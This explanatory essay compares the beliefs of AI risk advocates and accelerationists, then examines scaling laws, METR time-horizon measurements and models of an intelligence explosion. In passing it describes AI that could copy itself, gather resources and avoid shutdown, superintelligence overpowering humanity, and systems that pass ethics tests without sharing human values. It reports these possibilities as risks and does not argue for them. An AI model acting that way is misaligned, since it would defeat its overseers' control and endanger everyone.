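# Superintelligence premises shared by AI risk advocates and accelerationists

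## Who are the AI risk advocates and the accelerationists, and what do both believe?

AI risk advocates argue that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future, and that preventing this is urgent. Accelerationists hold that AI development should go faster as a matter of principle. Their dispute became public news in 2023, in the months after a wide audience saw through OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT how far the technology had come. The two groups want opposite policies, but many people on both sides start from much the same beliefs: that machines will match and then surpass human intelligence, that AI will help build better AI, that intelligence brings power, and that what happens next will shape the very long run.

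Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains, including science, business and military strategy as well as chess. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers, or humanity, intend. Good behaviour during testing is not enough to show alignment. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, points out that a system can give the approved answers on an ethics test without having human values.

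### AI risk advocates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded that institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, are at the far end of the range. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die, and they say they are not exaggerating. They think governments can still prevent anyone from building one. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if no aggressive policy response comes soon. They reason that developers grow neural networks through training rather than designing them, so developers can't reliably choose a system's goals or check them, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would treat people as obstacles.

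A p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. These figures are hard to compare. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in AI, has spoken of a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024 he put the "existential threat" at more than 50%, with no time limit. MIRI quotes both figures, but they cover different periods and possibly different events, so we can't tell from them alone whether Hinton grew more worried.

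Many people share MIRI's worry but not its confidence. In a post titled *Book Review*, one reader agrees with the book's thesis but would insert "probably" before "dies". On the forum LessWrong, several commenters on *The Problem* objected that its argument relies on a very fast jump from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI. They argued that if a few years separated the two, people could study the weaker systems and use them for safety work. One commenter thought a three-year gap would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Another replied that the hopeful stories about that period seemed wild, and that the people telling them were the overconfident ones.

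Others have only signed a warning. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and two other leading researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, signed it, but signing did not commit them to any particular probability of extinction.

Opponents call everyone in this range "doomers". The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, thinks the label is misleading because few people who raise safety concerns say that humanity is doomed. He notes that people who want rules for power stations aren't called electricity doomers. Even the most alarmed people aren't hostile to technology. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, lists perfect health and immortality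 among Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity. MIRI also expects that safe ways to build such AI exist in principle, but doesn't expect anyone to find them soon.

### Accelerationists

People called "accelerationists" have less in common with one another than the risk advocates do. The oldest strand comes from the English philosopher Nick Land. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land describes capitalism as a runaway process in which commerce and industry keep stimulating each other, with no purpose except growth. Mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". Land offers little in the way of a programme, because he thinks nobody is in a position to carry one out. He told an interviewer in 2025 that people cannot command the process but can move with it (Sobchak, *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*). Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams set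 out a left-wing version in a 2013 manifesto. They wanted the technology without the capitalism, but Land considers the two inseparable.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is much younger. The physicist Guillaume Verdon announced it on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. He admits the post was partly a joke, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. The movement's name mocks effective altruism, which tries to do the most good per unit of effort and has long championed AI safety research. Verdon and a colleague later set out e/acc's ideas more soberly in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue from thermodynamics that life and intelligence spread because they are good at capturing energy. They consider markets a form of intelligence too, and believe people should help this process towards its limit, the "technocapital singularity". They profess "no particular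 allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence need not stay in living bodies, and they think it will have to leave them to reach the stars.

The philosopher Émile Torres reports in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that Verdon has put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero". But Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder of e/acc, calls alignment work valuable "reliability engineering". According to The New Atlantis, both founders oppose using fear as the main guide for technology but don't oppose alignment research itself.

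The best-known text from accelerationism's industry strand is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). He defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and predicts an "intelligence takeoff". He argues that any slowing of AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls a form of murder. He names Land and Verdon's online persona as patron saints.

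Andreessen agrees with them less than his homage implies. He takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land but reverses Land's point, arguing that the machine serves us and that people will always be the masters of technology. He says he is against both utopia and apocalypse, and that change only happens on the margin. He even expects employment to stay high at any level of technology, because human wants are endless. Someone who believed that machines were about to outperform people at everything would have to argue hard for that claim, but the manifesto supports it with only a sentence or two of textbook economics. Land foresees humanity's displacement and e/acc's founders are relaxed about it, but Andreessen doesn't seem to consider it.

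### Leaders who fit neither group

Some of the most powerful people in AI have sounded like risk advocates while behaving more like accelerationists. Elon Musk once compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". In March 2023 he joined other signatories of an open letter in asking laboratories to pause work on anything stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. He founded his own laboratory, xAI, the same year. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that AI will "most likely" lead to the end of the world, but that great companies will appear in the meantime. Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* treats the remark as typical of the industry's gloomier recent mood.

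Dario Amodei of Anthropic told an interviewer that AI could reach his company's fourth safety level between 2025 and 2028. According to MIRI, Anthropic associated that level with AI that could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely, or that had become a primary source of national security risk. Leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

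OpenAI and Anthropic both grew out of worry about AI and now build it at the frontier, a history that makes hypocrisy too simple an explanation. According to Farrell's *The Singularity is Nigh!* (2023), Altman, Musk and others set up OpenAI as a non-profit so that it would confront the dangers of machine intelligence. Money then poured in, and some employees left to found Anthropic because they feared that OpenAI now cared more about the opportunities than the dangers.

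### A common ancestry

The origins of these ideas help explain the mixture. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, developed the idea in a 1993 essay. According to Farrell's summary, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within three decades, after which AI would drive its own further development and ordinary human history would end. The result could be delightful or awful, depending on whether machines enhanced human minds or displaced them.

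In the 1990s, people who took such ideas seriously gathered on the mailing list of the Extropians, a Californian group that wanted technology to remove every human limit, including death. Yudkowsky, then a teenager, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both wrote there. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) later gave the risk advocates much of their vocabulary. MIRI, the best-known institution on the risk side, began as something close to an accelerationist one. Yudkowsky helped found it in 2000, as the Singularity Institute, to bring superintelligence about sooner, and according to The New Atlantis it began to concentrate on the dangers only in 2005.

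Land developed his views separately. He taught philosophy at the University of Warwick, where he and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit in 1995, a collective that mixed French theory with cyberpunk fiction and rave culture. He took the call to "accelerate the process" of the market from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. By 1993 he was already describing capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence. He told Compact that he had "no idea" how much influence he had in the technology industry and that he was not in regular contact with anyone there.

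The newer accelerationists draw on both traditions. A footnote to the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* credits Land with the view of capitalism as a form of intelligence. Andreessen cites Land on the techno-capital machine and, a few lines later, Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who turned Vinge's idea into an optimistic forecast for 2045.

Some critics conclude that the two sides hold versions of the same outlook. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres coined an acronym for the family of ideologies, TESCREAL, which Prospect magazine expands as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres writes in Truthdig that on a five-foot map of ideologies, accelerationism and effective altruism would lie about an inch apart, with the field that studies AI's present harms some three feet away. Torres therefore sees the disagreement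 between the first two as a family dispute. Farrell compares them to rival sects after a religious schism, and says their battle crowds out practical questions. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar argument in *The AI Con* (2025), which treats predictions of doom and promotion of AI as two sides of the same hype. The usual reply is that people can share forecasts without sharing values, just as two people can agree about who will win an election while one campaigns for the winner and the other against. In an interview that Torres quotes, Verdon grants that he and the effective altruists agree on quite a few things, but says that they are optimising for different things.

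### The four premises

Both the charge and the reply assume that the forecasts are shared, but the extent to which they are depends on how strongly they are stated. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three claims: AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly yield systems far beyond the most capable humans, and those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive. Each claim, he observes, combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. A person can accept the direction but doubt the speed and scale, and Williams himself leans that way.

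Risk advocates and accelerationists share four premises, here called the superintelligence premises. Each can likewise be stated in a weak form, about what is possible in principle, or a strong form, about what is likely within years.

1. AGI from scaling. In the weak form, machines could match people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and scaling (more computing power, more data and larger models, with broadly the same methods) is one way that they might get there. In the strong form, scaling will probably produce AGI within years.
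2. An intelligence explosion. Weakly, AI could do research on AI, so that progress feeds on itself. Strongly, this loop will start within years and will carry AI from about human level to far beyond it in a short time.
3. Power from intelligence. The weak form holds that a much more intelligent agent could gain much more control over the world. The strong form holds that a superintelligence, or whoever commands one, is likely to be able to overpower everyone else soon after it arrives, and that this could happen within years.
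4. A cosmic future decided this century. On the weak reading, life from Earth could spread through space, and the way AI develops could affect what kind of life that is. On the strong one, decisions about AI in the next few years or decades will probably settle the matter for good.

The weak forms of the premises require few assumptions. Anyone who thinks that brains work by ordinary physical means, and that a machine could reproduce everything in them, already accepts most of the weak form of the first premise, and Williams counts that assumption as part of any responsible scepticism. The strong forms require more, and they depend on one another. For instance, if AI takes many years to go from human-level to superhuman, rivals and governments have time to respond, and the strong form of the third premise loses much of its support. The dispute on LessWrong over a three-year window was about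 this point, and everyone in it accepted the weak forms.

MIRI would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. Andreessen says "we are poised" for a takeoff but gives no date.

The second premise covers different kinds of feedback loop. MIRI worries about a loop inside AI development, in which a system improves its own design and so becomes better at improving it. Land describes a loop between commerce and industry that has been running for centuries. Andreessen wants a market-driven loop between intelligence and energy. All three expect growth that feeds on itself, and their texts can sound alike, but evidence that AI speeds up AI research bears directly only on MIRI's loop.

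The third premise has firmer support on both sides. Yudkowsky and Soares believe a superintelligence would crush humanity in a conflict. The e/acc founders write that higher forms of intelligence are better at finding and using resources and "will be naturally statistically favored". These predictions are nearly the same, but the attitudes towards them differ. Andreessen agrees that smarter societies outperform others on almost every measure, but he expects the advantage to go to people who have machines.

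Torres finds the strong form of the fourth premise among longtermists, the effective altruists who give most weight to the far future because most of the people who could ever exist would live then. According to the Truthdig account, many of them believe that the next few years or decades of AI could determine whether the universe fills with conscious beings or stays lifeless. Verdon wants civilisation to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Andreessen envisions our descendants living in the stars but sets no deadline. Of the four premises, risk advocates could most easily drop this one, because the deaths of the eight billion people now alive would be reason enough to want superintelligence stopped.

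## Will scaling up today's methods produce AGI, and how soon?

The argument that scaling leads to AGI is that some future model will be an AGI if three trends continue. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Its loss measures how badly it does this, and falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. The first trend is that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add training text and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), so they can estimate a large model's loss before they pay for it. The second is that models with lower loss have tended to be better at translation, exam questions, programming and much else. The third is that companies keep buying more computing power.

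Some steps in the argument that scaling will produce AGI are better supported than others. Researchers have measured loss falling as models grow, across a wide range of sizes. Lower loss has so far come with greater ability, and the prediction of AGI extrapolates from that pattern.

### The Chinchilla formula

A 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues set off the race for size. It implied that a developer with ten times the computing budget should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that this balance was wrong, and that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They fitted the loss L with a formula:

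L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because what a person will write next is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

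The team's test model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94, for those values. It gives 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81, for ten times the parameters and data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so this improvement requires about 100 times as much computing power.

This hundredfold increase in compute lowers the total loss only from 1.94 to 1.81, but it halves the part that scaling can remove, from 0.247 to 0.124. Another hundredfold increase would halve that part again. A loss of 1.94 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 6.9 equally likely tokens. At 1.81 the number is 6.1, and at the floor it is 5.4.

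Chinchilla is decent evidence that models with lower loss are more broadly capable. It was trained with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model from the same laboratory, but had a quarter of the parameters and used more than four times the data. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a broad test of exam-style questions.

But the formula has no term for ability, and nobody knows what loss, if any, would correspond to AGI. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of them routine, while solving a hard problem may depend on a handful. Small gains can also compound. Suppose a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 12% of such tasks; at 95% it will finish 36%, and at 99%, 82%. Steady improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden new skill, and it is hard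 to predict from the loss alone when that skill will appear. The textbook-style overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats "emergent abilities" as a separate topic from compute-optimal training.

### What "scaling" means now

Developers have also partly moved away from the way of building models that the formula describes. Its ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. A company with many customers also cares about the cost of running the model, and according to the same overview, many developers now train small models on far more text than the rule recommends.

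Two other uses of compute matter more for the argument about AGI. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Developers also let models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses computing power on each question as well as in training. The Chinchilla formula covers neither. People who say today that "scaling works" usually mean all of these together, which is a looser claim than the one Hoffmann and colleagues tested and is harder to refute.

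Reinforcement learning can also make a trend look better for a while than developers can sustain. It began as a small part of the training budget, so developers could multiply spending on it quickly. Once it makes up a large share, that spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

### Who relies on scaling, and who doesn't

Sam Altman summarized the premise in September 2024, writing that deep learning "worked, got predictably better with scale". In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, extrapolated from the growth in effective compute between past models and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

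Among risk advocates, the AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, relies on a measured trend in the length of tasks that AI can do. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) admit that this trend has flaws but call it "the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation".

Accelerationists tend to be vaguer than risk advocates. Andreessen wrote in October 2023 that his loop between intelligence and energy should "drive them both to infinity". This assumes that more input yields more intelligence, but he gives no curve to show how much. The e/acc founders appeal to thermodynamics, which a training run would be even less able to confirm. Risk advocates have done more of the empirical work on this premise, and accelerationists who want numbers often use the same charts.

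Some prominent people in both camps don't need the premise, or doubt it. Yudkowsky was writing about the dangers of superintelligence about fifteen years before Kaplan's study. When he debated the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, he had in mind a small project with the right insights, not companies buying ever more chips. His argument is about what happens if anyone builds a superintelligence, by whatever route. If scaling stalled, he might expect to have more time, but he would have no reason to think the danger unreal. The success of scaling also does little to confirm his reasoning about what a superintelligence would want.

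Guillaume Verdon's dissent is about hardware. He wants far more computation, but he is betting that today's processors are the wrong way to get it. His company, Extropic, is developing "thermodynamic" chips, which use the random jitter of electrons to draw samples from probability distributions. Ordinary chips have to simulate this process, which uses extra energy.

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning and welcomes the prospect of AI succeeding humanity, has deeper doubts about today's methods. Many believers in scaling revere his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Yet in September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he doubted large language models were the way forward. He argued that they learn to imitate what people would say, whereas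 an intelligent agent should learn from what happens after it acts. The growth of reinforcement learning has moved the field some way towards his view, but today's systems still start from human text and do most of their learning before anyone uses them.

### Measuring ability in human working time

Since loss doesn't translate into ability, forecasters have looked for a direct measure of ability. The most widely used is a benchmark that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its chart has become famous, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, calling the benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

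METR first pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long the successful ones take. AI agents, meaning models equipped with tools and able to work through many steps, then attempt the same tasks. For each agent METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which that chance is exactly one half. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can keep working; agents usually finish several times faster than people do. Success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about two and a quarter hours, had uneven results on tasks that take people between 90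 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original GPT-4, from early 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had one of five hours and 20 minutes. The estimated pace depends on the starting date used. The last column below shows when the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) if each trend continued from Opus 4.5.

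| Trend measured since | Doubling time | Growth per year | One working month reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | about 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | about 7 times | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 17 times | February 2027 |

The reason growth sped up matters for extrapolating it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had thought there was a reasonable case that much larger reinforcement learning runs would push the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. They didn't, and he found progress perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump. The later estimates in the table show faster growth than the ones he had, but his observation still counts against the idea that each big increase in training brings a large jump.

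The trend has held up under some scrutiny, but the individual time horizons are less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

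Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. His statistical reanalysis finds that tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, while above that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Part of the rapid growth after GPT-4 thus came in a range where longer tasks were barely harder, but growth beyond 30 minutes is harder to explain this way.

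By early 2026, METR's test had too few long tasks to measure the newest models precisely. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for just five of those; it estimated the others. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. An interval that wide is consistent with very different accounts of the trend. In May METR added a warning that its suite couldn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. In November it published results from a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

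### Checkable tasks and open-ended work

Even a perfect measurement of METR's original tasks would leave open how well AI agents can do messier work. A program can grade those tasks automatically, and they need little background knowledge. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, not what someone who knows the project could do. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

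One reason to expect this gap to last is that reinforcement learning needs a grade for each attempt. A computer can grade millions of attempts in coding and mathematics, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was worth choosing. Models may therefore improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to grade, which are also the easiest to build benchmarks for.

METR's November tests included some tasks that are harder to verify. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, and both depend on the tastes of human graders. But designing a useful evaluation is ordinary work for an AI researcher,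 and a system that can't do it is not yet AGI by the usual definition.

Figures from inside the laboratories support the same conclusion. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of the research tasks delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a stricter standard, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Extending METR's trend with other benchmark scores gives nearly 27 hours for the best models of September 2026. For real work, Naam calculates about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark figure is 133 times the first and 177 times the second.

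That contrast probably overstates the shortfall. The 27-hour figure is an extrapolation beyond what METR could measure. Researchers also delegate some tasks that turn out to be impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam takes up in an addendum. The definition of a task also matters a great deal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That announcement and the 46% can both be true if many of the tasks researchers delegate are not well defined. OpenAI adds that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

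The best reply to the objection comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was perhaps the most famous open problem in the field. Williams thinks the proof may be the most important mathematical advance in a century. A computer can check a finished proof, but Claude could not have used one to find out partway through whether an approach was promising. Training on checkable problems has evidently produced some ability to search for a long time without feedback, which is a good part of what people mean by judgement. Still, Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, and the search had a definite target, whereas a manager deciding what a company should do next has no stated theorem to prove and no proof checker.

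Believers in scaling can also point to METR's follow-up studies, which found roughly similar exponential growth in other domains, starting from different levels. If performance on open-ended work is growing at a similar rate from a lower level, the delay is modest. Even Naam's factor of 133 is only about seven doublings, which would take under two years at the pace since 2024 and under four at the pace since 2019.

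Naam argues that AI's horizon is growing more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at the 80% standard grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend, so the gap has been widening. Four months at one company is a short record, and a change in what researchers chose to delegate could distort it, since people hand over harder jobs as they come to trust the tools. If the gap keeps widening, scaling might automate most well-specified computer work within a few years while AGI stays much further off, unless AI's growing contribution to AI research changes the pace.

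## Can AI that improves AI set off an intelligence explosion?

Arguments for an intelligence explosion start from a feedback loop in which AI does research that improves AI. People disagree about how strong this loop is, because each improvement also uses up an easier idea and leaves harder ones for the next round.

### From Good to Yudkowsky

In 1965, I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Good was both an accelerationist and a risk advocate. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes his claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Yet he called it the last invention people need ever make only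 on condition that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

He didn't say how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long each step would take. Without those numbers, "unquestionably" is too strong. The first machine might design a successor 10% better than itself, but the next improvement might be only 1%, and the one after that 0.1%.

Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) forecast that superhuman intelligence would be possible within thirty years. It considered four routes: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. Vinge thought all four depended on better hardware, the biological route indirectly, so his forecast was largely about computers. He also argued that if people could build a machine as intelligent as themselves, there was little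 doubt they could build a more intelligent one "shortly thereafter". People still disagree about how short that interval would be.

Ray Kurzweil expects progress to accelerate smoothly, with no break when machines take over the work. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he complained that people expect the future to resemble the present because they overlook exponential trends. In *Reinventing humanity*, he estimates that the pace of innovation doubles every decade, so the whole twentieth century achieved about as much as 20 years at the pace of the year 2000. At that pace, the next 20 years' worth of progress would take 14 years, the 20 after that only seven, and the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years' worth. In Edge's *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?* (2004), he notes that computers already work out many details of their successors' design, and he expects the acceleration to continue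 once technology fully controls its own development.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AI to leave its earlier trend behind very quickly once it becomes good enough at improving itself, even if it has improved at a human pace for decades before that. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he tried to make this a question that evidence could answer. He argued that it depends on the return on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much extra thinking power an AI gains by using its thinking power to improve itself. He proposed that each side write down its return-on-investment curve and say which alternatives history has already refuted. Kurzweil's trend can't settle the question by itself, because computer chips improved exponentially for decades while the human brains that designed them didn't speed up.

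Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this kind of rapid self-improvement, which they nicknamed "foom", in 2008. When the debate came out as an e-book, Econlib (2013) published two objections. The first was that intelligent people, even those who study intelligence for a living, don't keep getting smarter. That comparison is weak, since nobody can yet rewrite their own brain or run a thousand copies of it. The second was that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. They surely do, but sometimes only after a great many doublings, as in a colony of bacteria, so the objection gives no reason to think that AI would level off near the human level.

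### How much does research pay?

The disagreement fits into a short model. Let S be all the research done so far, and let the ability of AI software, A, depend on it:

A = S^r

Each doubling of S multiplies ability by 2^r, so r measures how well research pays. Now let AI do all the research, at a speed equal to its ability:

dS/dt = S^r

If S starts at 1, the first doubling takes (2^(1−r) − 1)/(1 − r) units of time, or 0.69 units when r is 1. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

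| r | First doubling | Each later doubling takes | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.71 times as long | 0.03 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 0.69 | just as long | 0.69 | 6.93 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 1.23 times as long | 5.01 | 23.3 |

At r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings would occur within 2 units of time. That is physically impossible, so the model must fail before then, perhaps when the software uses its chips as efficiently as any software could. At r = 1, growth is exponential, which is roughly Kurzweil's picture. At r = 0.7, AI keeps improving without limit but each doubling takes longer than the last, so an r below 1 rules out an explosion but not superintelligence.

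The three cases look much alike at the start and separate only later. The first doubling takes between 0.59 and 0.77 units of time, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. An observer might therefore have trouble telling the start of an explosion from an ordinary burst of progress.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, used a central value of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, so progress accelerates fairly gently. They assumed that r falls as software nears its limits, and thought a software explosion had about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated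 r separately for several kinds of software and got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish but values above 1 for some other kinds, with wide uncertainty.

Evidence from manufacturing supports the lower values of r. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* reports that in many industries production grows exponentially and costs fall exponentially, but production doubles faster than costs halve. If cumulative production is used as a proxy for S, this implies an r below 1. Progress in those industries looked automatic because the effort behind it kept growing. The comparison is loose, since making more of a product isn't the same as doing research on it, but it shows that steady progress can hide diminishing returns.

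### The shortage of computing power

The model also leaves out equipment. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and the chips for those experiments are scarce. Suppose that research speed depends on the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of experimental compute, and that the supply of chips stays fixed. The equation becomes dS/dt = S^(r/2), and now only an r above 2 gives an explosion. At r = 1.5, which exploded in the simpler model, each doubling would take about 1.19 times as long as the last. (Some estimates of r already allow for compute, and applying the full discount to those would count it twice.)

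Even this version is favourable to an explosion, because it assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for missing chips. If the two inputs can't replace each other at all, research moves at the pace of the scarcer one, and a million AI researchers would mostly be waiting for compute. People who expect an explosion reply that better researchers would choose better experiments, learn more from small ones and write code that gets more out of each chip. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied the question using data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They found that labour could replace compute in one model, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments.

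A similar argument concerns the parts of research that AI doesn't yet do well. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the figure to estimate the effect on research as a whole. He calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagree.

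In a discussion of Kwa's post, one reader considered a job that was half coding, with the other half a strict bottleneck. Code output could then at most double, unless people were writing code they didn't need. An eightfold rise is therefore some evidence that the bottleneck isn't strict. But another reader described how extra code could be wasted, which would undermine this inference. A team can now test many more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

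### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until the autumn of 2026, evidence about AI improving AI came mostly from the companies themselves. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, then worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models free of charge. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

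METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement used AECI, an Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's chart, reproduced in 凤凰网's Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), shows the yearly gain rising from about 15 points to about 29.

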